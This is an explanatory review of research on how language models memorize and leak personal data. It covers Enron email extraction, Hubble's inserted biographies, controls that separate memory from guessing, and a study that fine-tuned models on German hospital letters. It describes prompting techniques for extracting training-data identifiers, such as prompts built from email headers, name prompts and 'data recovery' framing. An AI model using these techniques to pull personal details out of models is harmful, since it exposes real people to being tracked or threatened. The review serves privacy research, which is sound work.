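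LoRA could be an exception. At 1 bit per parameter, the 5.6 million parameters that Szep and colleagues trained at rank 8 could barely store the data of the 50,000 customers. At a given rank, LoRA also trains more parameters in a larger model, because the matrices it adds must match the dimensions of the existing ones. The capacity estimates are only a rough guide here, because they come from models trained from scratch, and matrices added to a pretrained model may store more or less per parameter.

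### Why storage still matters in pretraining

Pretraining datasets are far larger than a model can memorize. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can retain the specifics of only a tiny fraction of its training text.

Personal identifiers alone would fit easily in even a small model. The 27,262 phone numbers on the Enron checklist contain at most 0.9 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, Pythia-70M could store about 140 million bits, but it reproduced only a handful of the numbers per run. The limit is evidently that the numbers must share this capacity with everything else in the training data.

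Allen-Zhu and Li tested this competition directly. They made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", meaning biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. The remaining eighth covered a smaller set of people, with 100 exposures to each fact. Adding the junk cut the models' capacity for facts about this smaller set by a factor of about 20. More exposures reduced the loss. Compared with training on 100 exposures without junk, capacity fell by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Filler that repeated the same 1,000 people caused no loss, which suggests that filler interferes with memorization only when it is varied.

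Morris and colleagues saw a similar effect in real, deduplicated web text. When trained on very small datasets, their models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With larger datasets, the success rate fell until it was no higher than for passages outside the training data. At that point, the models were relying on general prediction skill and had no detectable memory of individual passages. A larger model needs more training data to reach this point, which would explain why size matters in pretraining. The result also suggests that a model trained on a very large dataset is unlikely to remember an identifier from a single, unremarkable document.

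### Learning from fewer exposures

The early evidence on learning speed comes from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured the share of positions in the training text at which the model's most probable next token was the correct one:

$$M(f) = \frac{\text{positions where the top prediction is correct}}{\text{all positions tested}}$$

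They then counted how many passes through a dataset of about 103 million tokens each model needed to reach a given share. Models of all sizes reached 40% within the first few passes. Larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90%, including when the researchers held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) constant.

Larger models had memorized more of the training text before they began to overfit, so overfitting does not fully explain the difference. A model overfits when its predictions on new text start to get worse while those on the training text keep improving. Developers often stop training at that point, but doing so would not have prevented this memorization.

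A model with 355 million parameters reached high accuracy on nouns, proper nouns and numerals sooner than on verbs and adjectives. This matters for privacy because names are proper nouns and phone numbers are numerals. However, the measure counts any correct prediction as memorized, even the obvious last word of a common phrase. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the measure probably overstates how much of the difference between larger and smaller models is due to memory.

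### A controlled test with inserted biographies

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed this ambiguity by randomly choosing which texts a model would see and how often. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each combination with and without inserted test material. This material included template-based biographies of fictional people, each with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and long identification code. It also included the openings of real court judgments, which describe the person bringing the case.

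They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they also deleted any documents in the web text with passages that matched the inserted material. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

On the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable at fewer copies. The two can be compared numerically with membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen held-back one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect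 separation.

| Copies of the biography in training | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A single copy of a biography had almost no effect on the smaller model and only a slight one on the larger. The gap between the models was widest at 16 copies, and at 256 both reached the maximum score. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on an 8-billion-parameter model that had not trained on any of the biographies, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

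The table also allows a rough comparison of the effects of size and repetition. Interpolation between the rows on a logarithmic scale suggests that the larger model would match the smaller one's 16-copy score after about 5 copies, and its 64-copy score after about 24. The models' exact sizes are 1.2 and 8.3 billion parameters, so a sevenfold increase in size had about the same effect as a threefold increase in copies.

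This exchange rate comes from one pair of models and applies to detecting training text, which is easier than extracting it. Morris and colleagues found cases where membership inference worked almost perfectly even though the model could not complete any of the training passages. The Hubble scores therefore show that the larger model retained more from the same number of exposures, but they don't show how many more email addresses it would output.

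### Forgetting during later training

A model can memorize a detail and then lose it as training continues on other text. Tirumala and colleagues interrupted training, gave the model one pass over a batch of new text, and then returned to the original data. Accuracy on the new text fell quickly, then levelled off. The lowest value, which they called the forgetting baseline, rose steadily with model size.

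Larger models may therefore retain more of what they saw only once. But the baseline, like the learning-speed measure, does not subtract what the model would have predicted correctly without seeing the batch. That amount also rises with size, so some of the apparent resistance to forgetting may just be better prediction.

Wei and colleagues studied forgetting by inserting test material during only part of training. When they inserted it only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one that saw the same material spread over the whole run. During training, memorization rose while copies were being inserted and declined after the insertions ended, even for texts with 256 copies.

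All six models in this experiment had one billion parameters, so it shows that later training can erase personal data but does not test whether larger models forget more slowly. The result matters for fine-tuning because fine-tuning usually comes at or near the end of a model's training, so there may be little or no later training to erase what the model has memorized.

### Dilution in a larger corpus

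Wei and colleagues inserted the same number of copies into the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token corpora, so the copies in the larger corpus had five times as much other text between them. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly every test. The researchers concluded that the frequency of a detail relative to the size of the corpus determines the risk, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more text.

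Dilution complicates comparisons between models from different developers. A developer with a larger model often also has a larger training corpus, and these two differences have opposite effects on memorization.

Dilution did not fully protect personal data in the larger models. A biography that appeared 64 times made up a tiny share of the 500-billion-token corpus, but the membership test could still identify it perfectly in the 8-billion-parameter model.

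### What the tester already knows

How much of a memorized biography a model reproduces depends on the prompt. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the smaller corpus, Wei and colleagues recovered missing details with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies of a biography, provided the tester already knew most of the other facts about the person. In one version of this test, the prompt gave every fact except one, and the model had to pick the missing fact from a short list. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only a name.

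Some details were also easier to extract than others. The models could reproduce email addresses accurately with every type of prompt. They could reproduce the identification code when given the preceding biography, but when given only the name, they tended to continue with a generic statement. So a failed prompt is weak evidence that the model doesn't contain the detail.

The wording of the repeated text matters too. The researchers trained another pair of models on different paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. When the prompt supplied all the other facts, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 89%, down from 100% with identical copies. But when the prompt gave only the name, it generated more of the details than the model trained on identical copies, apparently because varied wording helped it connect them with the person. The 1-billion-parameter model trained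 on paraphrases did not generate the details from a name alone.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe a similar effect. When each invented person had only one fixed biography, models memorized the text but could answer almost no direct questions about it. Someone whose phone number appears in many different documents may therefore be easier to target by name than someone whose number appears in many copies of one document. But this evidence comes from synthetic biographies, and real documents vary in less regular ways.

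### Repetition in the Enron emails

Real training data shows the effect of repetition on a larger scale. Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often each address and phone number on their Enron checklist occurs in the Pile, and checked which ones appeared in the output of at least one of their 63 runs.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses in data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers in data | Phone numbers recovered |
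|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 (0.2%) | 564 | 8 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 (0.3%) | 8,566 | 135 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 (0.3%) | 4,323 | 64 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 (0.7%) | 8,238 | 245 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 13,232 | 335 (2.5%) | 4,146 | 264 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 4,422 | 1,191 (26.9%) | 1,425 | 375 (26.3%) |

An address that occurred once had about a 1 in 600 chance of being recovered, and one that occurred at least 50 times had better than a 1 in 4 chance. The fifth of addresses that occurred at least 14 times made up 83% of those recovered. A common cause of repetition is an email signature, which is sent with every message and copied in each quoted reply. Someone who wrote a lot of emails at Enron is therefore much more exposed than someone who wrote a few.

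The recovery rates for rare phone numbers may include lucky guesses. Office numbers at one company often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possibilities for the rest.

Unlike in Hubble, these repetitions were not assigned at random, so frequent addresses may also have appeared in more prominent places, such as the headers that the prompts imitate, or followed a more predictable pattern. Still, a 160-fold difference in recovery rate is hard to attribute to these factors alone, and the randomised Hubble results also suggest that repetition increases recovery. The table pools all seven models and all three prompt styles, so it cannot show whether larger models reproduce details with fewer occurrences.

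### Comparing the strength of each factor

In the Enron experiment, size and repetition both had very large effects. Given blank email headers, a Pythia model nine times as large as another produced roughly 40 times as many real addresses. The recovery rate was also about 40 times higher for addresses that occurred at least 50 times than for those that occurred 6 to 13 times. This doesn't mean the two factors are equally strong, because the top group has no upper limit and some of its addresses may have occurred hundreds or thousands of times.

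Hubble gives a fairer comparison because the researchers controlled both factors. There, seven times as many parameters had about the same effect as three times as many copies, so proportionally, repetition was the stronger influence. The effect of corpus size is harder to express as a number. If only the number of copies per training token matters, a fivefold larger corpus would cancel out a fivefold increase in copies, and would more than offset the sevenfold increase in model size. Two corpus sizes are enough to show the direction of the effect but not to confirm that it is exactly proportional. (Design matters as well: at the same parameter count, deeper Hubble models memorized slightly more than shallower ones.)

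Repetition of personal details also varies more than model size does. Some people's details occur once in a corpus and others' occur hundreds of times, while models in the same family rarely differ in size by more than a factor of a hundred. Repetition therefore strongly influences whose details a model reproduces, and a larger model extends the risk to people whose details occur less often.

Several conditions in fine-tuning on personal records favour memorization. The dataset is small, so other data dilutes each record less, the model trains on every record again in each pass, and there may be little later training to make it forget them. If model sizes differ mainly in learning speed, the larger model should have memorized more after a few passes, and the smaller one should catch up as both approach complete memorization. This prediction comes from pretraining experiments, and fine-tuning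 may work differently. In hospital records, for example, Szep and colleagues found that the frequency of a detail had only a weak effect on whether the model reproduced it.

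## How can memory be told apart from good guessing?

Larger models are generally better at guessing email addresses from names and company formats, and at inferring other details, such as a city from remarks about the weather and the local football team. Their higher scores could therefore reflect better guessing as well as more memory. Researchers have several ways to separate the two, and their results suggest that both increase with size. The share of correct answers that comes from memory varies widely, from almost none in a test on multilingual web text to nearly all in a model fine-tuned on the Enron emails.

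### Real and invented addresses

Models invent far more contact details than they reproduce. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-1.3B sentences leading up to a contact detail, and only 27 of the about 1,632 address-like strings it wrote were real. The model also wrote 939 different phone numbers per run, of which 15 were on the Enron checklist. An earlier study with the same model and prompts reported 245 addresses and 27 phone numbers without separating real ones from invented ones.

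The genuine share is the proportion of these strings that match the checklist. Makhlouf and colleagues report it for three models prompted with blank email headers.

| Model | Address-like strings per run | Real addresses | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 379 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6,382 | 263 | 4.1% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4,963 | 374 | 7.5% |

Between the two Pythia models, the number of strings rose about 17-fold and the share that were real rose about 16-fold, so both contributed to the increase in real addresses. The starting share is very rough because it depends on a single address. GPT-J-6B produced fewer strings than Pythia-1.4B, but more of them were real.

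Even so, the larger models could just be guessing better. A model that has memorized no addresses but has learned Enron's address format and which names are common will still produce more real addresses than one that combines names and formats at random.

### How much the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leakage comes from cues in the prompt. They measure how much of the correct answer *s* is already visible in the prompt *p*:

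$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

The calculation ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it leaves out endings such as .com, scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by the length of each part. If a prompt mentions Ada Quill and Lark Choir, the invented address ada.quill@larkchoir.example scores 1 because both parts appear in full in the prompt.

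The researchers tested three multilingual models on text in 32 languages from mC4, a public web corpus that all three had trained on. They collected about 49,000 cases in which a name, an email address and a phone number occurred together. In the true-prefix test, each model received the 100 tokens before the identifier and used greedy decoding. In a second test, the prompt gave the person's name, sometimes with their other contact detail.

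| Model | Emails, true prefix | Phones, true prefix | Average cue score, correct emails | Average cue score, other emails | Emails, name prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT2-560M | 111 (0.23%) | 17 (0.03%) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.06% |
| mGPT3-1.3B | 364 (0.75%) | 91 (0.19%) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.04% |
| mGPT3-13B | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.06% |

The two larger models share a design, so they give the better size comparison. The 13-billion-parameter model has ten times as many parameters as the other and reproduced 45% more email addresses from true prefixes. At every size, however, most of the correct answers could largely be inferred from the prompt. The success rate was close to zero for email addresses with a cue score below 0.5. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a prompt that contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax number differing in one or two digits.

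Model size had no clear effect on the results of the name prompts. About 80% of the addresses that the models got right were at Gmail, usually with the person's name before the @ sign. The largest model also got only three of its correct addresses in this test right when given true prefixes, which suggests that it was guessing addresses from names.

A high cue score does not prove that a model guessed, because a cue can also help it retrieve something it has memorized. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on 16,826 cases whose email addresses were not in the training data. At any cue threshold, the success rate was almost the same as for the training cases. Memory thus appears to have added very little in these tests, and the larger model's advantage may come mostly from better guessing.

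They also found little sign of memorization when they used other methods. Eight kinds of membership inference scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on average, where 0.5 is chance. When the prompt simply asked for a list of personal email addresses, the largest model produced 140 real ones, about 0.3% of those it wrote, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model produced 217.

### Does this explain the Enron results?

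There are three reasons not to apply this conclusion to every model and dataset. One is that a cue score can be high even when the answer is hard to guess. If Ada Quill's address were quill57@larkchoir.example, the same prompt would reveal five of the seven characters before the @ sign and all nine of the counted characters after it. The score would be

$$\frac{5 + 9}{7 + 9} = 0.875$$

A model with no memory of the address would still have to guess the number 57. A test that accepts only low scores would exclude this case, so it can miss real memorization.

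Another reason is repetition, since an average over a large web corpus gives little information about the few addresses that occur many times. In the Enron experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues, addresses with at least 50 occurrences made up 5% of the checklist but 65% of the addresses recovered.

The cue effect was weaker when Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J-6B on Enron emails. The 333 addresses the model reproduced from true prefixes had an average cue score of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for those it missed. This gap is about half as large as in the multilingual models. Cues clearly matter here too, but memory may explain more of the reproduced addresses than in the multilingual models.

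In reply to Luo and colleagues, Zhang and Mireshghallah point out that a prompt asking for any Enron addresses contains no clue to a particular person, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 listed 50 real ones. Of the addresses it gave, 82% were real, a much higher share than for any of the older models. This is only partial evidence of memorization, because the prompt names the company and many Enron employees' names are public. DeepSeek could have combined those names with the company's address format.

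### Leaving out the easy answers

The simplest control is to remove addresses that anyone could guess from a name. In their test with named people, Zhang and Mireshghallah discarded every address that matched one of six templates, such as first name and surname joined by a dot, or first initial followed by surname. They did not apply this filter to DeepSeek-V3.1's free list, so the model's initial 15.5% recall in the test with named people is better evidence of memory than that list.

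The size trend that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-Neo remains after easily guessed addresses are filtered out, although the counts are much smaller. The filter also discards standard addresses that the model did memorize, and it may keep addresses that follow a rule the researchers did not think of.

### Decoys and unseen people

A second control is to ask about people who do not exist. Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 Enron employees and gave each an email address made from a short fragment of the name and a two-digit number. They checked that none of the addresses occurred in the Enron emails. The models produced none of these addresses, even after further training that raised their scores for real people.

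This shows that the models were not getting numbered addresses right by luck, but real addresses may be easier to guess than these decoys. The sample is also small, so zero successes in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. DeepSeek's 15.5% is far above that, but Qwen3-8B's initial 0.5% is below it.

A fairer baseline uses real details of the same kind that weren't in the training data, as Luo and colleagues did. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) applies this control to LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the Enron emails, then tested it on those emails and on others. Given the preceding text, it recovered 1.95% of email addresses from the fine-tuning data and 0.12% from the unseen emails. For phone numbers,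 the rates were 1.75% and 0.05%.

If the rates for unseen emails measure guessing, guesses account for about 6% of the recovered email addresses and 3% of the phone numbers. This is almost the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. Less dilution in a small fine-tuning dataset may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and languages.

### A model that never saw the data

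Researchers can also keep the question fixed and change the model. Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with and without a particular text *x*:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{average score with } x \text{ in training} - \text{average score without } x$$

A text that is easy to guess gets a high score both from models trained with it and from models trained without it, so the effect of guessing cancels out when the scores are compared. This comparison takes a lot of computation because each text needs its own retrained model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) had to train 50 additional models to test 50 short sequences in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, even with a GPT-2 model of only 124 million parameters.

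Hubble avoids much of this burden by testing many randomly inserted biographies at once. A model that is merely better at predicting biographies should do equally well on inserted and held-back ones. The larger Hubble model's higher membership inference scores are therefore the clearest evidence that the effect of size is not just better guessing.

Researchers can estimate how much a fine-tuned model is guessing by testing its base model, which never saw the fine-tuning data. Furukawa and Oprea gave invented people synthetic contact details, so the base model could not have memorized them. Even so, given only a name and allowed fifty answers, Qwen2.5-7B produced 7.9% of the email addresses in the medical dataset before fine-tuning and 15.9% afterwards, so guessing could account for about half of its final score. For cities, it produced 11.1% before and 15.7% after. Because this baseline differs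 between models, Furukawa and Oprea also subtract it when they compare model sizes.

Some of the increase after fine-tuning may still come from guessing. Fine-tuning can teach a model which address formats and cities are common in the dataset, and this would improve its guesses about people whose records it was not trained on. Testing the fine-tuned model on such people would show how much of the gain comes from these general patterns.

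### Subtracting the general preference

An attacker may not have the base model. Furukawa and Oprea's method instead puts two prompts to the same fine-tuned model, one about the target and one that names only the kind of detail, such as "The date of birth is". For each candidate answer *C*, it calculates

$$\text{score}(C) = \log f_\theta(C \mid \text{target prompt}) - \log f_\theta(C \mid \text{general prompt})$$

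Suppose a model has trained on a record stating that Ada Quill lives in Duluth. We can compare the probability it gives to "Duluth" after the prompt "The home city of Ada Quill is" with the probability it gives after "The home city is". The difference shows how much the information about the target, in this case her name, raises the probability of that answer.

| City | Probability, target prompt | Probability, general prompt | Difference in natural logarithms |
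|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 20% | 25% | −0.22 |
| Houston | 10% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Duluth | 4% | 0.2% | 3.00 |
| Boise | 1% | 0.5% | 0.69 |

Chicago is the most probable answer to the target prompt, but it is even more probable when the prompt names nobody. Including Ada Quill's name makes Duluth 20 times as probable, so the subtraction moves Duluth from third place to first.

The method can also mislead. If she lived in Chicago and training had raised the probability of that answer from 25% to 60%, its score would be log(60/25) ≈ 0.88, far below the score for Duluth in the table. The probabilities of common answers have less room to rise, even when the model has memorized them. A name can also hint at a person's region or age, so a high score is not proof of memory. Furukawa and Oprea use the subtraction only to reorder the top 20 candidates for birth dates and the top 10 for cities. They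 leave it out for email addresses, which depend so strongly on the name that a general prompt gives no useful baseline.

Tiwari and colleagues use a similar comparison to measure memorization in pretrained models. They count a sequence as memorized only if its ending is likely after the true prefix and much less likely after 5,000 random passages of training text. They applied this test to OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 to 13 billion. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would usually count as memorized failed the test.

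The number of sequences that passed rose with model size, but their share of all correct completions generally fell. Larger models therefore memorized more, and their ability to complete common text grew even faster. The rising genuine share in the Enron experiment is consistent with this, because it measures the share of generated addresses that were real, while Tiwari and colleagues measured the share of correct completions that came from memory rather than guessing.

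The short endings tested were names of people, places and organisations, many of them famous, so the figures are not estimates for private contact details. Each model also had its own threshold, and small models are harder to calibrate, so the exact change with model size is uncertain.

### Why a correct guess can still do harm

If a model reveals someone's address or home city and a stranger uses it to threaten or find them, the harm is the same whether the model memorized the detail or guessed it. It therefore makes sense to count every correct detail when measuring exposure, as Makhlouf and colleagues do.

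Whether a model memorized a detail depends on what its training data added. This matters to developers because removing an address from the training data can prevent the model from memorizing it, but won't stop the model from working out the same address from a name and a company's format. It also matters to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records. The records may not have increased the risk of revealing a patient's email address if the base model could already guess it. But if the fine-tuned model memorized the address together with the patient's diagnosis, it can also reveal the diagnosis, which it couldn't have worked out from a naming rule.

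## What happened when models of 1 to 12 billion parameters were fine-tuned on hospital records?

In an experiment on letters from a Munich hospital, fine-tuning tended to make small models reproduce more people's names and larger models fewer. After fine-tuning, the larger models still produced more distinct names than the small ones, counting only the correct name for each passage. But all the counts were low, and models that had probably never seen the letters scored about as high as models fine-tuned on them. Much of what the experiment measured may therefore be guessing.

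### The letters and the task

In a study published at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Szep and colleagues used 26,306 German discharge summaries written between 1996 and 2014. A discharge summary is a letter to the doctor who takes over a patient's care. It covers the patient's history, diagnosis and treatment, and often has a section called "Procedere" that lists next steps, such as wound checks and appointments. The researchers used 80% of the letters to train models to write this section from the rest of the letter.

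The researchers masked every identifier they had detected in the follow-up plans, so the model never had to write a name. Names appeared only in the input and were not useful for the task. Many organisations would fine-tune in this way, for example to sort or summarise documents that happen to contain personal details. The experiment tests whether a model learns names that nobody meant to teach it.

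The researchers found the identifiers by combining search rules, a language model and manual checks. They labelled about 231,000, including about 114,000 names. The language model found nearly all the names but also flagged many things that were not names. A second automated pass filtered these out, though some errors probably remain.

The researchers fine-tuned seven models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families with QLoRA at rank 8. They chose the training settings for task performance, without regard to privacy, and stopped training when results on a separate set of letters no longer improved. Full fine-tuning could give different results. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) found that GPT-2 models copied almost no text after LoRA training but a great deal after full fine-tuning.

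After fine-tuning, all seven models generated plans that were more similar to the real ones. Their similarity scores rose from between 0.40 and 0.55 to between 0.70 and 0.74. The largest Llama model has about eight times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only slightly higher after fine-tuning, at 0.74 compared with 0.71.

### The ordinary test and the enhanced test

The usual test is a true-prefix test, in which the model receives the 50 tokens before a name in a letter and generates up to 25 more with greedy decoding. For example, if a letter contains "we discharged our patient Ada Quill", the prompt ends with "patient".

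The enhanced test adds the first letter of the name, so the prompt ends with "patient A". This narrows down the possible names and rules out most continuations that are not names, such as "in good condition". Even before fine-tuning, the extra letter raised the number of correct answers from 1 to 25 for the smallest Llama model and from 51 to 90 for the largest Gemma model.

The researchers counted a name as correct if it was at least 90% similar to the real one, so that misspelled or incomplete names could still count. This is reasonable for privacy, because a slightly misspelled name can still identify someone. But it may also count a different person's name as correct, such as Hofmann for Hoffmann.

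The table shows the number of correct answers, with the number of different names among them in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Enhanced, before | Enhanced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 (6) | 6 (5) | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 (13) | 8 (7) | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 (3) | 3 (3) | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
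| Gemma 3 4B | 12 (7) | 19 (13) | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 (39) | 40 (32) | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 (3) | 7 (3) | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

Even the highest figure, 91, is less than one in a thousand of the names in the letters. The cross-memorization counts are far higher because they include any name from the dataset, wherever it appears.

| Model | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Enhanced, before | Enhanced, after |
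|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,940 (719) | 1,604 (1,334) | 9,638 (3,974) | 11,754 (4,453) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 945 (558) | 4,803 (1,236) | 9,112 (3,221) | 13,920 (3,560) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,781 (1,002) | 5,469 (310) | 8,379 (4,083) | 7,564 (1,281) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,406 (1,090) | 1,539 (1,174) | 4,885 (3,349) | 7,143 (3,105) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,234 (883) | 499 (301) | 2,338 (1,352) | 5,925 (1,080) |
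| Gemma 3 12B | 1,183 (671) | 1,437 (770) | 8,934 (2,774) | 6,292 (3,098) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3,272 (1,528) | 9,185 (4,626) | 10,633 (6,466) | 11,650 (5,505) |

### Do the counts rise with size?

Szep and colleagues conclude that larger models reveal more personal data both before and after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning consistently increases the amount only in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

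The correct-name counts support the claim about base models, because they rise at every step in size in both Llama and Gemma, in both tests. The cross-memorization counts do not support it. In the enhanced test, they fall slightly with size in Llama, from 9,638 to 8,379. In Gemma, the middle model has by far the lowest count.

After fine-tuning, larger Llama models produced fewer names in total in the enhanced test (91, 57 and 48, from smallest to largest) but more different names (15, 25 and 29). The smallest model repeated each name about six times on average. In Gemma, both counts rose with size. The number of different names better reflects how many people a model exposes, and by that measure the smaller models in both families exposed fewer.

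The researchers also tested the three Llama models by drawing 32 random samples for each of the ordinary prompts, and the larger models again leaked more.

| Model | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Different names, before | Different names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 71 | 37 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 164 | 133 | 77 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 478 | 226 | 101 | 58 |

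After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model still gave about three times as many correct answers as the smallest model, although the gap between them in the number of different names had shrunk to 12.

### Does fine-tuning raise the count only in small models?

In the enhanced test, the number of correct answers rose after fine-tuning in all four models below 4 billion parameters and fell in all three larger ones. Other counts don't divide as clearly by size. Gemma 4B went from 12 correct answers to 19 in the ordinary test but from 38 to 24 in the enhanced one, so whether fine-tuning appears to have made it leak more depends on a single added letter.

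The two main tables contain eight before-and-after comparisons per model, covering two tests, two standards for a correct name, and both total and distinct counts. Across the four smaller models, fine-tuning raised the count in 21 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 5 and left it unchanged in 6. Across the three larger models, it raised the count in 7 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 17. The difference between the smaller and larger models therefore does not depend on a single measure. However, the comparisons are not independent, because all eight for a model come from the same training run.

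The pattern was weaker with random sampling. The number of correct answers fell in all three Llama models, including the two small ones, and only the smallest produced more different names. The fall was still steepest in the largest model, at 53%, compared with 13% in the smallest. By this measure too, fine-tuning was least favourable to privacy in the smallest model, but it did not clearly increase leakage there.

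The researchers also rank the Llama models by how much fine-tuning increased their leakage, with the 3-billion-parameter model first and the smallest second. That order fits the distinct counts in the enhanced test, which rose by 3 for the 3-billion-parameter model and did not change for the smallest. Ranking by total count would put the smallest model first, with a gain of 66 compared with 17 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

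### One model, fine-tuned five times

The gain of 66 was unusual. To compare privacy protections, the researchers repeated the ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest Llama model with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. The first run in the table below is the one in the main results.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Correct answers, enhanced | Different names | Cross-memorization, ordinary | Cross-memorization, enhanced |
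|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 15 | 1,940 | 9,638 |
| Run 1 | 91 | 15 | 1,604 | 11,754 |
| Run 2 | 36 | 15 | 376 | 10,078 |
| Run 3 | 29 | 13 | 643 | 6,995 |
| Run 4 | 36 | 12 | 2,925 | 7,043 |
| Run 5 | 36 | 15 | 2,262 | 13,307 |

The five runs average 45.6 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 25.6. Most of that spread comes from the first run, as the other four lie between 29 and 36. All five are above the base model's 25, which suggests a real increase, but usually of about ten correct answers. The number of different names averages 14.0, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and never exceeds the base model's 15. In this model, fine-tuning led to more repetition of names but did not expose more different names.

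The first run also produced the downward trend in the Llama totals. With a more typical 36 in place of 91, the totals after fine-tuning would be 36, 57 and 48, with no clear trend.

The cross-memorization counts vary widely between runs. In the ordinary test, the highest count is nearly eight times the lowest. Two runs are above the base model and three are below it, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either that fine-tuning raised leakage or that it lowered it. Changes of a few hundred in the other models, such as Gemma 12B's rise from 1,183 to 1,437, could easily be due to chance.

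The main results include only one run for each of the other six models. If their distinct counts varied as little as those of the smallest Llama model, the drop from 41 names to 29 in the 8-billion-parameter model would be too large to be due to chance. But larger counts may vary more, so repeated runs would be needed to tell.

### What do a base model's correct answers mean?

The letters were private, and the researchers kept them inside the hospital's own systems. The companies that trained the base models almost certainly never had them. Yet even before fine-tuning, Gemma 12B gave the correct name 90 times in the enhanced test, more than all but one of the fine-tuned models.

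A base model can get a name right without having been trained on the letter. Letters often mention a patient more than once, so the 50 tokens in the prompt may already contain the name, and the model only has to repeat it. The model can also guess a common surname, such as Müller after "Herr M". Senior doctors' names may appear on public websites, so a model could have memorized them from there.

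Larger models are usually better at all of this, so the rise with size in the base models may only reflect better use of the text in the prompt. It is therefore poor evidence for the researchers' suggestion that larger models have more inherent capacity to memorize.

Luo and colleagues' cue score would show which correct names were already in the prompt. But it would barely reflect the added first letter, which clearly helps models guess the name. A better control would be names that occur only in the 10% of hospital letters that the researchers set aside for testing the task.

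Another of the study's tests shows that the cross-memorization count is a poor measure of what a model has memorized. The researchers put the text from a letter inside instructions, one of which describes a "data recovery task" and asks the model to recover the original continuation. With this wording, the smallest fine-tuned Llama model's count rose from 1,604 in the ordinary test to 46,186, covering 17,725 different names. The base model, which had not trained on the letters, produced almost as many matches: 45,637, covering 17,282 names. Szep and colleagues nevertheless take the fine-tuned model's increase as a sign that the plain prompts underestimate memorization.

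A likely explanation is that the models copied names from the prompt. The text before one name often contains other names from the same letter, and any of them counts as correct in this measure. The number of correct answers for the name that actually came next was 2 both before and after fine-tuning, as one would expect if the models were copying.

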